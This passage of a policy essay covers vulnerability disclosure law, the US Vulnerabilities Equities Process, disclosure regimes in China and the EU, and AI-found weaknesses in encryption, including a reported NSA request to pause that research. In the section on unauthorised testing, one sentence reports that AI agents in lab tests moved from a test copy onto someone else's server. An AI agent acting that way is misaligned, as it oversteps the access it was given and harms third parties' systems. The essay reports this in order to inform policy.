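The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it only through temporary spending bills. It has lapsed twice according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), or "a handful" of times in two years according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The first lapse lasted about six weeks. A stopgap bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, so a lapse affects only new sharing.

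Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal and insists that it include an amendment making it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies over what people post. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has two bills that would extend the Act to 2035 and calls Paul "the impediment". The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. In November, three dozen business groups asked for a ten-year renewal and wanted Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

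On December 8, House members introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government through March 19, 2027 and extend the Act again. As of that day, Congress had not passed it, and without a vote the Act would lapse at the end of the week. The politics may get easier in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of one of Peters's bills, to lead the committee.

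The lapses seem to have done less damage than the business groups feared. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because companies that already exchange information can rely on existing contracts and habits. Gold Eagle is more vulnerable to this uncertainty than the older groups because it depends on companies signing up for something new.

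### Looking for a flaw without permission

The Act protects people who pass on a flaw but does much less for an independent researcher who goes looking for one. Reading the image library's code at home is legally safe almost everywhere, because the code is public and the researcher runs it on their own machine. To test the hospital's live website, however, the researcher needs the hospital's permission, and without it may be committing a crime even if they only want to help.

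Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The work must aim solely at testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harm, and the results must serve mainly to make the product and its users safer. But a later administration can withdraw this policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Copyright law has a separate exemption for researchers who get past a product's digital locks, and officials reconsider it every three years.

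Belgium and Portugal legally protect good-faith researchers who meet conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gave researchers no such defence, but in December 2025 a British minister said the government was looking at adding one.

AI agents make these rules harder to apply. Even if a researcher means well, an agent could move from a test copy onto someone else's server, as agents did in the tests at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the US policy, it matters whether the researcher set out to avoid harm, so one who limited the agent's network access would be in a much better position than one who only told it to avoid harm. The most useful protection is still permission in advance. If the hospital's supplier published a policy that listed what outsiders may test and promised not to sue, a researcher could follow it without hiring a lawyer.

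### A government that repairs flaws and uses them

An unpatched flaw in a common phone lets a criminal steal messages, but it also lets an intelligence agency read a foreign general's messages or the police read a kidnapper's. The US government therefore has reasons both to get flaws fixed and to leave them unfixed. The NSA has both kinds of reason, since it protects the country's classified systems and breaks into other countries' systems.

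The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about what to do, a board decides, by vote if necessary. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, which mostly want the flaw fixed. It considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether a patch is feasible. It weighs these factors against what spies, soldiers and police could do with the flaw.

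If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should normally hear about the flaw within seven working days. If the board decides against disclosure, it reviews the flaw again a year later. It can also choose a middle option, such as publishing a workaround while keeping the flaw secret, or telling only allied governments.

The argument for keeping some flaws secret is that they provide intelligence that is hard to get any other way, and that disclosing one does little to disarm a rival who holds different ones. This argument is strongest when others rarely find the same flaws. At the old estimate of 5.7% rediscovered per year, an agency that kept 20 flaws secret for a year would expect others to find only about one of them.

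The standard example on the other side is WannaCry, a program that disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England in May 2017 and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. Criminals spread it through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept secret for years. They used a stolen exploit that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so slow patching was also to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, far fewer hospitals would still have been exposed.

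AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret, because it may help others find the same flaws sooner. If others find half of all secret flaws within a year, an agency holding 20 should expect them to find ten. If they find half of the remaining flaws each month, they would find practically all 20 before the agency's first yearly review of whether to disclose them. The true rate is unknown, but yearly reviews look too slow when each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

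Little is public about how the process works in practice. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had decided to keep secret in earlier years. It doesn't publish how many it still holds, so outsiders can't work out what share it discloses. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, argues that the process was built to weigh secrecy against safety but that "the scales are tilted".

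### Could spies use what Gold Eagle collects?

The charter exempts flaws that come from researchers and that officials intend to disclose quickly. Most reports to Gold Eagle should qualify, since they arrive through VINCE, whose purpose is disclosure, but this still depends on what officials intend. It is less clear what happens to a flaw that the government itself finds by running a model over commercial software. There appears to be no public rule on how the process applies to Gold Eagle, which the Department of War helps manage.

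Even a firm promise to disclose every flaw would not stop an agency from using a flaw before it is fixed. The hospital's flaw was open for 110 days between the first report and the update, so an agency that saw the report on day 1 could have used the flaw for more than three months without ever asking to keep it secret.

A useful pledge would therefore have to cover use as well as disclosure. CISA has already written a similar promise into its model policy for people who report flaws in federal agencies' own systems, which commits to using the information "for defensive purposes only". If that promise covered everything Gold Eagle receives, the government would lose some intelligence, and outsiders would find it hard to check compliance. But a company deciding whether to hand over a hundred unpatched flaws in its products has little other assurance, and foreign companies have even less reason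 to assume good intentions.

### Two days in China, 24 hours in Europe

Since September 2021, companies that provide software or network equipment in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Nobody may give unpublished details to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, that the reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking. If so, China has the same conflict of interest as the US, but companies there can't decline to report flaws.

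The Log4j flaw was an early test of the rules. The Alibaba Cloud engineer who found it told the project's maintainers, which the rules allow. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly, according to Chinese press reports.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports of severe incidents and of flaws that attackers are using. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because the duty is limited to these cases, it produces a much smaller collection of secrets than China's. It would never apply to most of the thousands of flaws that AI models have found this year.

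| | China | EU | US, under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Any flaw in its products | Flaws under attack and severe incidents | Nothing |
| First deadline | 2 days | 24 hours, with more detail by 72 hours | None |
| Who receives the report | A ministry | A national response team and ENISA | Whoever the company chooses |
| Telling others | No details abroad, except to the product's maker | The company must also inform affected users | Allowed, with legal protection |

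A hypothetical company makes network equipment for hospitals, with engineers in Shenzhen and customers in Germany and the US. On Monday, an AI tool in Shenzhen finds a serious flaw. The company has agreed with an American coalition to keep such findings private for 30 days, but on Wednesday it has to break that agreement because it must report the flaw to the Chinese ministry. The Shenzhen engineers can't tell the coalition what they found. On Friday, attackers start using the flaw, and the company must send the EU an early warning by Saturday. It also has to tell its German customers, although China restricts what anyone may publish before a patch exists.

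The company can meet the last two duties together by telling German hospitals to switch off a feature without explaining the flaw. It can avoid the first conflict only by keeping its searches and their results away from its Chinese staff until a patch is ready. Microsoft did something similar in August 2025, when it stopped sending sample attack code to security companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. As a result, a hospital in Shanghai with the same equipment gets worse protection, in a country whose companies already can't use the strongest American models.

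These barriers do not block all sharing. Mosk found that more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products after Glasswing began, so people outside China still examine these products and publish what they find.

Sharing is easiest between close allies, especially when it reveals no secrets. The Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have exchanged intelligence for decades. In June 2026 they issued a joint statement warning leaders about attacks using the most advanced AI, and said "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They also told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. This advice is sensible, but it includes no fix for the hospital's technicians to install. The allies share details of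 flaws in secret, and the US charter allows for agreements that prevent the US from disclosing a flaw shared by a partner without that partner's consent.

### A weakness in the mathematics

Some weaknesses take longer to patch than the weeks assumed so far. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered weaknesses in some encryption methods that the internet relies on. These weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in anyone's code, so they were there from the start. The companies had reported them to the US government and described them as no immediate threat to the public.

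When a browser connects to the hospital's booking site, the two computers first agree on a secret key, usually with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. These methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so in 2024 NIST published replacements known as post-quantum standards. The companies say their findings don't affect those standards.

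Replacing a cryptographic method is much slower than patching a library. Both ends of every connection have to support the new method, including old medical devices whose makers may have gone out of business. The new method also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

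The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested a simple way to think about this. Let s be the number of years the data must stay secret, m the years needed to change methods and b the years until someone can break the old one. Some data will become readable too early if:

s + m > b

If patient records must stay private for 20 years and the hospital needs three years to switch encryption methods, the old method has to hold for 23 years. If it holds for only ten, anyone who recorded the hospital's traffic during the switch will then be able to read all three years of it. Switching in one year would protect two of those three years' traffic, but the hospital can't protect what it has already sent.

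The usual 90-day disclosure deadline is useless here. Publishing the weaknesses in March would have helped attackers long before most organisations had moved to the replacement, but staying silent would have left people with no reason to hurry. Officials and companies published the remedy and kept the weaknesses secret, which was possible only because the replacement already existed.

### What officials and companies have said

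On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the change. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed finding exists and also saw no immediate threat.

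Officials have not named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites. Both can be true, since a method can be worth replacing before anyone has broken it. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway.

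Because the details are secret, the public has to trust the NSA, and cryptographers have reasons to hesitate. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. This time, however, the NSA has urged people to abandon methods that its own codebreakers might have hoped to exploit. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk about the briefings. Having NIST speak would be easy and would probably help. Briefing cryptographers and letting them talk is riskier, because a hint about which method fails, and roughly how, could save an attacker much of the work.

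### Should the research pause?

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. According to this account, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials fear that China might steal the work. Soghoian, citing Reuters, says the NSA has already imposed a shutdown. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency was disputing the reports by December 8. In a joint statement that doesn't mention a pause, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings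 and tightened security, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But Goldwasser opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, as a pause would, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and because people trust a method only after many experts have failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

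The best argument for pausing the research is that its findings could be stolen. A method of attack that nobody has worked out can't be stolen, and a pause of a few months might let banks and governments change their systems first. But a pause binds only those who agree to it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could. Hospitals will also need years to finish the change. Securing the findings deals with theft more directly, and it leaves researchers free to learn which security methods are weakest and need replacing first.

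Continued research has already caught one problem early. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, so the company could publish the details at once. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is choosing new methods anyway. If researchers had stopped before July, hospitals might have spent years moving their records to a method that was already weak.
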